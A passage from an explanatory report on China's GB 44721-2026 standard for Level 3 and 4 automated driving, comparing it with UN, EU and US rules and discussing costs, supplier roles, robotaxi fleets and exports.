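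The framework also has confirmation tests. A European proposal from April 2026 on the wording of Regulation 185 would let assessors choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in its safety case, and run some tests in simulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For example, if a carmaker claimed that its car always stops for unlit lorries, assessors could test the car with one.

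A May 2026 proposal to amend the draft GTR, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gave numbers for a few details. It set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a provision on fallback stops and required recorded images to cover the 7 seconds before and the 7 seconds after an event. The adopted text may differ. If it kept the 7-second limit, images of a crash ten seconds after a takeover request would not show the traffic when the request began. Under the Chinese recorder draft, the system saves up to 15 seconds before a collision.

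The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Does the Chinese standard cover all of it?

In January 2026 China's representative told the UN working party that the national rule drew on the GTR draft and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The ministry's August statement, in Zhitong Finance's translation, refers to "coordination" between the core technical requirements. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the ministry made a stronger claim, that the standard fully covers GTR 26's core technical requirements.

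That claim is convincing for what a manufacturer must do before sale. Both texts require the system to drive at least as well as a careful or attentive driver, to behave safely in normal traffic, in danger and during failures, and to hand over control safely. Both also require a management system, a safety case and three kinds of testing. China covers data recording, cybersecurity and software updates in separate mandatory standards, which should make little difference to a manufacturer that has to meet them all.

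The claim is weaker for rules that apply after sale. The Chinese standard requires manufacturers to manage accidents and updates, but published accounts mention no duty to send the authorities regular reports like those under GTR 26. The planned standard on reporting safety events is unlikely to be ready before spring 2028, and the ministry acknowledged in August that it still had to improve the supporting standards on incident data. Manufacturers could therefore sell newly approved Level 3 cars for most of a year before even the text of the reporting rules is final.

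The accounts also mention no requirement for remote shutdown and no ban on learning in the car. The second omission may matter less, because a car that rewrote its own driving software would no longer match the approved type. Remote shutdown matters more because, if a manufacturer discovers that its cars don't detect a common type of lorry, switching the system off remotely will be much faster than asking 100,000 owners to stop using it. The draft traffic law would let the authorities suspend a dangerous system, but this would protect people only once the cars stopped using the system.

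Two differences in scope are deliberate: China leaves out Level 5 and automated parking.

The ministry lists three kinds of additions: more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, more user information and training, and a unified system of test scenarios. The more detailed requirements include the draft's expressway figures and give engineers and inspectors specific criteria to check.

Standard scenarios make cars easier to compare, but manufacturers can prepare for them. Tests that an assessor picks from the safety case are harder to prepare for, though one assessor's tests may be much harder than another's.

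The Chinese standard and the UN rules may diverge. On 18 November 2026 China joined Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States in seeking authority to prepare amendments to GTR 26 and Regulation 185. They plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029. China would then have to revise its standard to stay aligned, perhaps less than two years after the standard takes effect.

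### The European Union

The EU has had binding rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, such as a robotaxi district, or on a fixed route between two hubs. It also covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after its occupants get out.

The regulation also covers "dual mode" vehicles, which a person can also drive, but they may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary. It therefore does not cover a car that drives itself on the motorway and hands over to its driver without stopping.

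The rules on remote help are more precise than the published accounts of China's rules. A remote operator may not drive the vehicle, but may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may also ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

The EU restricts driverless vehicles mainly by number. They enter the market under a small-series scheme that exempts them from some ordinary vehicle rules but limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year across the Union. In 2022 the European Commission planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024, but in March 2026 it was only beginning to lift the limit, starting with valet parking, as it explained in that month's amendment.

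The amendment caps valet parking at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. The formulas described earlier, which apply to other driverless vehicles, excuse a crash if the hazard appears too late. The stricter duty is reasonable in a car park, where a car can always go slower. If a child might step out from behind a pillar 3 m ahead, a car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 5 m/s² has to stay below about 13 km/h to stop in time.

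The EU instead requires Level 3 cars to comply with UN Regulation 157. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Germany granted the first approval under the regulation to Mercedes-Benz in December 2021.

Regulation 157 covers only motorway-type roads. In the EU, a Level 3 function for city junctions, which the Chinese draft allows, would need a special exemption for new technology until Regulation 185 applies. Bennett Jones expects the EU to incorporate Regulation 185 soon and make compliance a condition of sale for systems at Level 3 and above.

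Even after a driverless vehicle is approved, EU member states can regulate its use in traffic and in local transport services, much as Chinese cities decide where robotaxis operate.

### The United States

No American authority approves a car before sale. Instead, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of these standards tests whether a car can drive itself. A company can therefore sell a car with an automated driving system and ordinary controls without showing the federal government a safety case.

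US federal control comes mostly after vehicles are on the road. NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. Since 2021 it has also ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The June 2025 version of that order gave them five days to report serious crashes and let them report many minor ones monthly.

Vehicles without manual controls need an exemption or a rule change from NHTSA, because several federal standards were written for vehicles with a driver. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to adapt its standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lighting to driverless designs. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill of early 2026, proposed raising the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and requiring manufacturers to prepare a safety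 case.

The United States helped sponsor GTR 26, and in January 2026 NHTSA asked the public whether the regulation conflicted with federal standards. Its safety case requirement is hard to reconcile with federal law, which requires safety standards to be objective, meaning that anyone who runs the prescribed test gets the same result. Two competent reviewers can disagree about a safety case. Congress could change the law, or NHTSA could adopt only the parts of GTR 26 that it can turn into objective tests.

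US states decide whether driverless cars may operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Texas long required no permit, but a 2025 law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless operation.

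After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits within about three weeks, finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change how they behaved after a collision. Almost a year after the crash, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. The permit suspension was the quickest of these measures and the most like an approval system, because the state could withdraw a permission that the company needed.

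Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car with no driver commits a traffic violation. The draft Chinese traffic law goes further and would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for the violation.

### The rules side by side

The Chinese column includes some provisions known only from the June draft.

| | China, GB 44721-2026 | UN, GTR 26 and Regulation 185 | EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | United States |
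|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding from July 2027 | GTR needs national rules; Regulation 185 binds members that apply it, from January 2027 at the earliest | Binding | Binding vehicle standards, none on driving competence |
| Who approves | Industry ministry | National authorities under Regulation 185 | A member state's authority | No federal approval; states may require operating permits |
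| Levels covered | 3 and 4, except parking | 3 to 5 | Driverless vehicles in three uses; Level 3 comes under UN Regulation 157 | No federal driving standard for any level |
| Fixed numbers | Mostly for Level 3 | Few | Some, for example on cut-ins and pedestrians | For equipment and crash protection, not driving |
| Safety case | Required | Required | Similar documentation required | No general federal requirement |
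| Independent tests | Third-party laboratories | Confirmation tests, some possibly virtual | Approval authority or its technical service | None required before sale |
| Remote operation | System may not rely on help to drive | Remote shutdown required | Operator may assist but not drive | Mostly left to states |
| Reporting after sale | National reporting standard planned | Prompt, follow-up and annual reports | Manufacturer reports to approval authorities | Crash reports to NHTSA |

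### A robotaxi without a steering wheel

Suppose a company has built a four-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals and wants to run it in Shanghai, Hamburg and San Francisco.

In China the company needs type approval from the industry ministry. The standard provides for vehicles that can't be driven manually, since the draft reportedly lets their systems switch off only at a standstill. But the robotaxi must also meet China's other vehicle standards, some of which may be written for vehicles with a person behind the wheel. The ministry's 2018 approval rules let a manufacturer apply for an exemption from conditions that new technology can't meet. The operator then needs registration, the city's permission and a transport licence.

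According to UN News, the UN also had to adapt existing regulations to vehicles without driver controls, and it amended about 90 of them when it adopted GTR 26.

For Hamburg, the company could apply to Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, which can grant EU approvals for Level 4 vehicles in small series. KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* lists a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system as one precondition. The robotaxi fits the category for vehicles that operate in a predefined area, and German law determines where it may operate. The 1,500-vehicle limit covers all the EU cities the company wants to serve.

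In San Francisco, the company first has to work out whether it can certify that the robotaxi meets federal safety standards. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, certified in 2022 that its vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals met all of them. NHTSA began investigating that claim in 2023. It closed the investigation in August 2025 by giving Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads, and Zoox had to withdraw its statements that the vehicle complied. With a federal exemption, the company in this example would apply for California's permits and show that it could pay $5 million in damages.

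Limits on vehicle numbers affect companies more than the paperwork does. A company that wants 10,000 robotaxis of one type would need seven years of EU registrations, or four years of US exemptions if NHTSA kept renewing them. Published accounts of the Chinese standard mention no such limit, so China could be the easiest of the three places to build a large fleet once a model has passed, although cities could still restrict how many vehicles operate.

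In the US, a car that keeps its steering wheel and other ordinary controls needs no federal exemption for missing ones, so the limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles does not apply. Waymo built its fleet from such cars, although the unused steering wheel adds cost and takes up space.

### Approval before sale or self-certification

Prior approval lets someone outside the company look for mistakes before they hurt anyone. This matters more for driving software than for most car parts, because a flaw in one version affects every car running it. Self-certification works well when the standard is a measurement, such as a stopping distance, because the agency can buy a car and repeat the test. It is less suited to a standard such as "as safe as an attentive driver", because the company has to judge its own argument that the car meets it.

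Supporters of self-certification can reply that approval delays good systems as well as bad ones. If a robotaxi system would prevent ten serious injuries a year in a city, 20 preventable injuries would occur during a two-year review, and nobody would blame the reviewers for them. Approval can also slow safety fixes. The best public evidence that automated cars can be safer than human drivers comes from American fleets driving on public roads.

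The two approaches also catch different faults. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each drive 200 km a day, and a fault injures someone once every 100,000 km. A 15,000 km road test has a 14 percent chance of exposing the fault, but in the fleet it will injure about two people a day. A regulator that receives prompt reports can act within days, though people will already have been hurt.

Suppose the system causes one death every 100 million km, twice the rate of the attentive drivers in the earlier example. The fleet drives 73 million km a year, so it may well finish its first year without a death. Neither a short approval test nor a year of crash reports would reveal the problem. A reviewer who reads the safety case might find the cause, such as two sensors that fail in the same lighting conditions.

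A sensible system needs both review before sale and reporting afterwards, and would let fleets grow as evidence accumulates. The EU requires prior approval and reporting, but its small limit on vehicle numbers is the same for a company with ten years of good results as for a newcomer. The United States collects crash reports but has no federal review of how the system drives. China reviews systems thoroughly before sale but has no national reporting afterwards. That gap will be most harmful in the standard's first years, when regulators have the least experience of how approved systems behave.

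### How far approval in one market helps in another

Regulation 185 should eventually let a manufacturer use one approval in every country that applies the regulation. At the working party's January meeting, Switzerland asked whether the draft's rules on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive other countries' approvals. Britain's representative said they would apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A small country can therefore accept driverless vehicles without employing its own experts in safety cases.

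A member that accepts another authority's approval has to trust that authority's judgement. This is easy for a headlamp, because its light output can be measured. With a safety case, a manufacturer might apply to whichever authority accepts the weakest argument, and every other member would receive vehicles approved on that basis. Shared guidance and the implementation workshops that the UN working party set up in September 2026 could reduce the differences in how authorities judge safety cases.

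Driving also varies between countries in ways that headlamps don't. A robotaxi's flawless record in Hamburg doesn't show that it can drive on the left, as it would have to in Tokyo or London, or read Japanese road markings. Other countries can recognize its approval only for the conditions covered by the evidence in its safety case. Even with that recognition, national or local authorities decide whether it may operate.

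None of these approvals has legal effect in China, which is outside the 1958 Agreement, so a European Level 3 car still has to pass the Chinese reviews and tests. But its manufacturer can reuse much of its approval work, because the Chinese draft's lane-keeping rules come from Regulation 157 and its figures for detection and takeovers are similar. The manufacturer would have to add evidence on Chinese traffic, electric bicycles and user training. SESEC advises European companies to identify where the Chinese standard differs from the international rules.

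A Chinese carmaker that wants to sell in Europe can apply to a European authority like any other manufacturer. The safety management system it built for the Chinese ministry should meet much of what that authority requires, but the carmaker would still need a reporting process that the Chinese standard apparently doesn't require.

American companies have no federal approval of their driving systems to show Chinese or European reviewers. They can offer data from millions of driverless kilometres, but the reviewers would still need evidence from local roads.

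## What changes for carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators

The standard puts its duties on the vehicle manufacturer, even when another company wrote the driving software. Most predictions of what these duties will cost and which companies they will force out of the market come from companies and analysts with a stake in the answer.

### The new work for carmakers

| Work | What the standard requires | What a company will probably need |
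|---|---|---|
| Documents | A safety management system and a safety case, both open to outside review | Full-time safety staff and detailed records from suppliers |
| Testing | Simulation, track and road tests during development | Its own test facilities or reliable access to someone else's |
| Driver monitoring (Level 3) | Checks on the seat belt, the driver's presence and the driver's ability to take over | A cabin camera and software to interpret the images |
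| Failures | A safe response to faults, including a minimal risk manoeuvre | A second means of braking and steering, with its own power supply |
| After sale | Management of incidents and updates | Engineers who follow the fleet for as long as people use the cars |

The system's status messages must also be clear to ordinary drivers at a glance, according to 快科技's *2027年7月实施！L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标发布* (2026), published when the final text became public.

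Li Jun, a Tsinghua University professor who studies automated driving safety, told Shanghai Securities News that carmakers would have to monitor their cars in real time and take lifelong responsibility for their safety (*自动驾驶汽车迎来安全新标尺*, 2026). The ministry's summary requires manufacturers to manage safety after deployment but mentions neither real-time monitoring nor lifelong liability.

The backup hardware is the most difficult item to add late. The driver can't be the only backup at Level 3, so carmakers fit a second electronic brake unit, a steering motor with two separate sets of windings, and two power supplies.

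No software update can add these parts to a car that lacks them. This matters to buyers because an industry analyst quoted in 天天值得买's *L3级自动驾驶落地在即!“新国标”公示、行业“大佬”给出明确时间点* (2026) said BYD, Huawei and others had already installed the hardware for Level 3 in their cars. Sensors and a fast chip are not enough if the car has only one steering motor. Even if a car has all the hardware, adding a Level 3 function changes what the authorities approved, so the manufacturer would have to go back to them before switching it on.

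### Costs and lead times

Jiang Han, a researcher at the Chinese think tank Pangoal Institution, expects carmakers to spend more on backup systems, faster chips, safety documents and insurance. Jiang told National Business Daily, in *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”* (2026), that larger production volumes would gradually reduce the cost per car, as they did for BYD's driver assistance.

快科技's *工信部给智驾上“紧箍咒”* (2026) reported that full validation and preparation for delivery would take at least a year and probably cost more than 100 million yuan. The article attributes this to a general industry calculation, names no source and doesn't say whether the cost covers one vehicle model or a system used in several, so the estimate is at best a rough indication of scale.

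Larger carmakers can spread fixed costs over more cars. As a rough figure, 100 million yuan spread over 10,000 cars is 10,000 yuan per car, which a buyer would notice, but over a million cars it is 100 yuan per car. Backup hardware is not a fixed cost, because the carmaker pays for it again in every car.

Companies also disagree about whether they have enough time. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association told Southern Daily that the July 2027 start date gave them fairly ample time to adapt (*自动驾驶强制性国标发布*, 2026). But the final text became public only ten months before that date. If validation takes a year, a company that waited for the final text can't finish by July 2027, while one that started from the February draft had more than 16 months.

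The standard doesn't require anyone to sell Level 3 cars, so a company that misses the date can keep selling Level 2 cars. But Level 2 cars must meet their own mandatory standard from January 2027, so the same safety engineers may be preparing evidence for both standards in the same winter.

### Will updates become slower?

快科技 also reported that the standard forbids carmakers from using customers' cars as test samples and from improving their driving models with data from ordinary owners. The first claim fairly describes the duty to test before release. The ministry's summary mentions no ban on using owners' data, and such a ban would make cars less safe.

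Yang Dongsheng, a senior vice president of BYD, said in October that nearly four million of the company's cars produce data from about 240 million km of driving a day, according to 羊城派's *自动驾驶彻底告别传统出行，智能汽车的高安全该如何做* (2026). That is more than all the official test vehicles in China had driven in total by the middle of 2026, which 金融界's *比亚迪杨冬生：L3级别有条件自动驾驶有希望在2028年落地* (2026) put at a little over 220 million km. Most of the driving by BYD's customers is uneventful, but a safety management system would be much weaker if the company could not search the data for rare hazards.

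The better-founded worry is that validation and official review will delay safety fixes. Suppose a flaw injures someone once every 50 million km, and 100,000 cars each drive 40 km a day. The flaw would injure someone about every 12 days. If validation and review take ten weeks, five or six people will be hurt before the finished fix can be released. The manufacturer can prevent these injuries by switching off the function in the meantime, but it may be unwilling to annoy 100,000 customers.

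A company can still release updates every month by validating several versions at once. That takes more engineers and computers, so slower updates will probably be a bigger problem for small companies.

### Reactions from the industry

He Zhiqi, an executive vice president of BYD, said the standard's central purpose was to draw a clear line between assistance and automation, according to IT之家's *比亚迪何志奇谈我国L3/L4自动驾驶系统安全强制性国标发布* (2026). He wrote that blurred boundaries had confused users and left no basis for deciding who was responsible, so clear rules protected both users and companies that took the technology seriously. Xu Jun, chief operating officer of the carmaker Leapmotor, told Yicai in *自动驾驶首部强标落地* (2026) that once the state sets a standard, Leapmotor will make products that meet it.

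Xiao and Ge reported that Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer of the French supplier Valeo's China business, called the standard a milestone that would force carmakers to improve and lead to a "survival of the fittest". Gu also expected it to remove policy barriers to mass production. Valeo sells sensors and driver-monitoring equipment, so stricter monitoring is good for its business.

Cui expects research, testing and compliance costs to rise and the gap between companies to widen. Cui thinks leading carmakers that develop their own systems will comply more easily, while small and medium-sized ones that depend on systems bought from other companies will come under clear pressure. Cui doesn't expect widespread price rises in the short term.

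The prediction about small carmakers is only partly convincing. Suppose 80 million of the 100 million yuan pays for evidence about a driving system that ten carmakers use, and each carmaker spends the other 20 million testing the system in its own car. If the supplier divides the shared cost equally, each carmaker pays 28 million yuan instead of 100 million. The greater danger for a small carmaker is that it won't understand the system well enough to defend it to reviewers.

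Jiang and Cui also differ on insurance. Jiang expects premiums to rise as liability becomes clearer, while Cui told the overseas edition of People's Daily that a clear safety benchmark would ease insurers' concerns (*自动驾驶有了统一“准入门槛”*, 2026). Both could be right, because insurers may become more willing to cover automated driving while charging manufacturers for risks that drivers used to carry.

A broker's report summarised in 中财网's *自动驾驶新国标落地加速赛道洗牌* (2026) made the harshest forecast, that the standard would eliminate carmakers without backup systems, data recorders or safety engineering, along with suppliers that offer only software. The report also recommended car industry shares. Its forecast about software suppliers looks doubtful, because the published requirements don't stop a carmaker from buying software, and the largest independent supplier expects to benefit.

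Most of the praise from named sources comes from companies that expect to benefit from the standard. The small carmakers that might leave the market have said much less in public. BYD's and Valeo's approval is therefore good evidence that large companies can accept the standard, but not of how it will affect competition.

### When a carmaker buys the system

Many carmakers buy their driving systems from specialists such as Momenta, Horizon Robotics (which sells chips and driving software) or Yinwang (Huawei's car technology company). The carmaker still has to run the safety management system, submit the safety case and answer the reviewers' questions. It can't transfer these duties to the supplier by contract, though a contract can make the supplier pay for a mistake.

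Jin Yuzhi, Yinwang's chief executive, said in October that the company had always seen itself as an "electronic screw", a maker of parts for carmakers. That understates its role, because its systems control when a car brakes. Jin also said that responsibility for safety passes from the driver to the system at Level 3. But nobody can fine or sue a system, and the draft traffic law names the vehicle's manufacturer or importer as the responsible party.

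Carmakers will want much more information from suppliers than they needed for Level 2. A supplier that won't hand over trade secrets could let reviewers inspect them on its own premises.

Yinwang publishes safety statistics from its driver-assistance systems, which have covered almost 17 billion km. That experience should help the company find unusual situations. The statistics don't show how the systems would perform at Level 3, because a human was supposed to be watching throughout and may have prevented many crashes.

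Gu Gongyao, a Momenta vice president, told Yicai that the standard would make the market harder to enter and strengthen leading suppliers that have complete testing capabilities. Among independent suppliers of city navigation assistance in China, Momenta had a 65 percent market share between March 2025 and February 2026, according to figures from the consultancy CIC cited by National Business Daily.

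Such concentration has a safety advantage, since a supplier that serves many brands sees more incidents than any one of them. If ten brands each have one car that brakes late for the same type of trailer, the supplier sees a pattern that no brand could detect from its own single incident. The brands benefit only if their contracts require the supplier to tell all of them. But one faulty release could affect most of the brands in the same week.

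### Who helped to write it

Momenta says it was deeply involved in the discussions on GB 44721-2026. Sun Hang's role shows that the state-backed standards institute was also involved. Published accounts don't fully list the companies that drafted the standard.

The main drafters of the related Level 2 standard include Yinwang, Xiaomi and BYD, according to 电动知士's *工信部发布L2级辅助驾驶国标，华为小米比亚迪参与起草* (2026). This gives some idea of who takes part in this work, but it doesn't prove that the same companies drafted the Level 3 and Level 4 text.

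Regulators need companies' help drafting the standard, because few people outside the industry know how these systems fail. But companies that take part learn early what a vague clause is supposed to mean, and they can argue for requirements that their own products already meet. Their influence doesn't seem to have produced a rule that favours particular sensors. It could matter more when words such as "reasonable" have to be interpreted, because a company that attended the discussions can cite what the drafters intended.

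### Launch plans since the standard

In June, before the standard was final, BYD's chairman Wang Chuanfu told shareholders that the Level 3 rules should arrive on 1 July 2027 and that BYD could then quickly launch a full range of Level 3 products, 天天值得买 reported. Yu Chengdong of Huawei said the company was ready for Levels 3 and 4 and was only waiting for the state to issue licences.

By October BYD was more cautious. Yang said Level 3 might arrive in 2028, with higher levels one or two years later. Wang had given a date only for the rules, so this isn't necessarily a delay, but "quickly" now seems to mean six to 18 months.

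Yang gave a technical explanation, saying that Level 3 has to be several hundred times safer than Level 2 and must cope with rarer and harsher situations. To see how such a number can arise, suppose a Level 2 system makes a dangerous mistake every 2,000 km and an attentive driver corrects all but one in 300 of them. The car then crashes once every 600,000 km. To match that record, a Level 3 system whose driver is reading has to go 600,000 km between dangerous mistakes, 300 times as far as the Level 2 system.

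He Xiaopeng, the head of XPeng, doubts that Level 3 is worthwhile. *何小鹏和华为对L3级自动驾驶的看法为什么存在分歧？* (2026), a self-published summary by 硅域亲历录, reports that he tried Level 3 in Europe and found that it worked in few places and improved neither comfort nor safety. He expects Level 4 technology in the second half of 2028 and the necessary laws between 2028 and 2032. If other carmakers agree with him and few Level 3 cars launch after July 2027, the reason might be their product choices more than any burden from the standard.

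Jin said in October that the ministry was conducting more Level 3 access tests. Ji Xuehong expects some carmakers to start commercial Level 3 service on expressways, where the operating conditions are easiest to define.

### Robotaxi operators

The three best-known Chinese operators had fairly small fleets when they reported their 2025 results, which include vehicles abroad.

| Operator | Robotaxis | Main places |
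|---|---|---|
| Baidu's Apollo Go | More than 1,000 (May 2025) | Wuhan and other Chinese cities, with 22 cities worldwide by October 2025 |
| Pony.ai | 961 (November 2025) | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen |
| WeRide | Nearly 750 (October 2025) | Guangzhou, Beijing and Abu Dhabi |

The fleets have probably grown since then. Pony.ai planned to have more than 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2026.

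Robotaxis that already carry test plates probably don't have to meet the standard in July 2027, because the ministry enforces it when a manufacturer seeks approval for a model. Published accounts mention no duty to refit vehicles on the road. If a robotaxi model already has product approval, new vehicles of that model get the same transition period as private cars. Shanghai's rules suggest that an operator that wants to move from a pilot to ordinary commercial service may need to replace its test fleet with an approved model.

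The operator often can't apply for that approval itself. Pony.ai, for example, puts its system into cars made by Toyota, BAIC and GAC, so the carmaker is the manufacturer under the standard. It needs evidence from Pony.ai, just as a maker of private cars needs evidence from Momenta.

Pony.ai told Shanghai Securities News that the standard gave the industry an authoritative exam syllabus and would speed up its work on robotaxis and Level 4 lorries. It also expected resources to flow towards leading companies with complete testing systems, presumably including itself.

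A national standard should make expansion easier if cities accept its test results, but it doesn't limit how many remote staff a city may demand.

Staffing could matter more than testing once fleets are large. Sidley cites an estimate that China will have 500,000 robotaxis by 2030 and 1.9 million by 2035. The combined fleets in the table would have to almost triple every year to reach the 2030 figure. Shanghai allows each remote officer to oversee at most three test and demonstration vehicles. At that ratio, operators would need about 167,000 officers on duty at once if all 500,000 robotaxis were on the road. At one officer for every 30 vehicles, they would need about 17,000. Unless cities relax their ratios as evidence accumulates, robotaxis will remain expensive to run.

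### Foreign carmakers and Chinese exports

Foreign carmakers face the same approval process as Chinese ones. SESEC expects the standard to raise the cost of entry for unprepared companies and advises European companies to calculate the cost of adapting.

Data rules are likely to cause foreign companies more trouble than the driving requirements. Under rules from 2021, companies must store important vehicle data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. This data includes footage from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. If a German carmaker's system brakes late in Shanghai, its engineers in Munich may not be able to watch the video without official clearance. The company therefore needs people in China who can investigate incidents and retrain the system.

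*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists further mandatory data rules for October 2027 and proposed ones for July 2028. A foreign company that designs its data system only for the July 2027 rules may have to rebuild it twice.

Tesla can apply with a camera-only car because the standard doesn't specify any sensors, but it has struggled to train its system for Chinese traffic. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China didn't allow Tesla to send training video abroad and the US government didn't allow it to train its system in China, so the company had used public videos of Chinese streets. Such videos can teach a system what a Chinese bus lane looks like, but they are a poor substitute for recordings from Tesla's own cameras.

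Other foreign carmakers have chosen to buy Chinese technology. Toyota, Mercedes-Benz and BMW all work with Momenta, which gives them local data and experience. But they would still have the manufacturer's duties for a system that their supplier understands better than they do.

Cui, Pony.ai and Wang Ning of Tongji University all expect the standard to help Chinese companies export because it matches international rules. Counterpoint Research suggests that the standard's stricter specifications could support mutual recognition of approvals. The expected help with exports is reasonable, since companies can reuse much of their approval work abroad, but mutual recognition is less likely while China stays outside the 1958 Agreement.

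Meeting the standard doesn't remove political barriers. The United States bars cars with Chinese-linked automated driving software from model year 2027 on national security grounds, regardless of how safe they are. Wang said BYD is making preparations in Europe, South America, South-East Asia and the Middle East.

### How to tell whether the standard speeded deployment

Simply counting Level 3 cars before and after July 2027 would be misleading, and the several baseline figures available are all easy to misread. The testing figures and the 2030 forecast come from Wan Gang, honorary chairman of the China Association for Science and Technology, as 金融界 reported.

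| Measure | Starting point | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 models approved | Two in 2025, with conditions | Companies may rush to get approval before July 2027, which would make the following year look slow |
| Level 3 share of cars | Forecast to exceed 35 percent by 2030 | Owners may not be allowed to use the function, or may not want to |
| Test and demonstration licences | More than 20,000 by mid-2026 | A fall could mean that vehicles have moved into ordinary service |
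| Distance driven in tests | More than 220 million km by mid-2026 | More testing could mean growth or a longer wait for approval |

The traffic law is the biggest complication in judging the standard's effect. If the law passes in early 2028 and Level 3 sales then rise, it may be the main cause. Low-speed driverless delivery vehicles are a useful comparison because cities have separate rules for them. If they spread quickly while growth in Level 4 cars and lorries stalls, the standard is a more likely cause. If growth stalls for both, the cause is probably something else, such as the technology or the cost of remote staff.

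The most direct evidence would be the time from application to decision, which the ministry could publish for each model, along with the number of applications that manufacturers withdrew or had to improve. If large carmakers waited six months for an answer and small ones waited 18, the standard would be slowing competition even if total sales were rising. The time between finishing a safety fix and releasing it would show whether approval delays updates.

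The speed of deployment also has to be weighed against injuries. If the standard keeps out a system that would have hit stationary lorries, the delay will have been worthwhile even if only half as many Level 3 cars are on the road in 2029 as companies had hoped. Nobody can observe the crashes a refused car would have caused, but the ministry could publish the faults that reviewers and laboratories found before approval.
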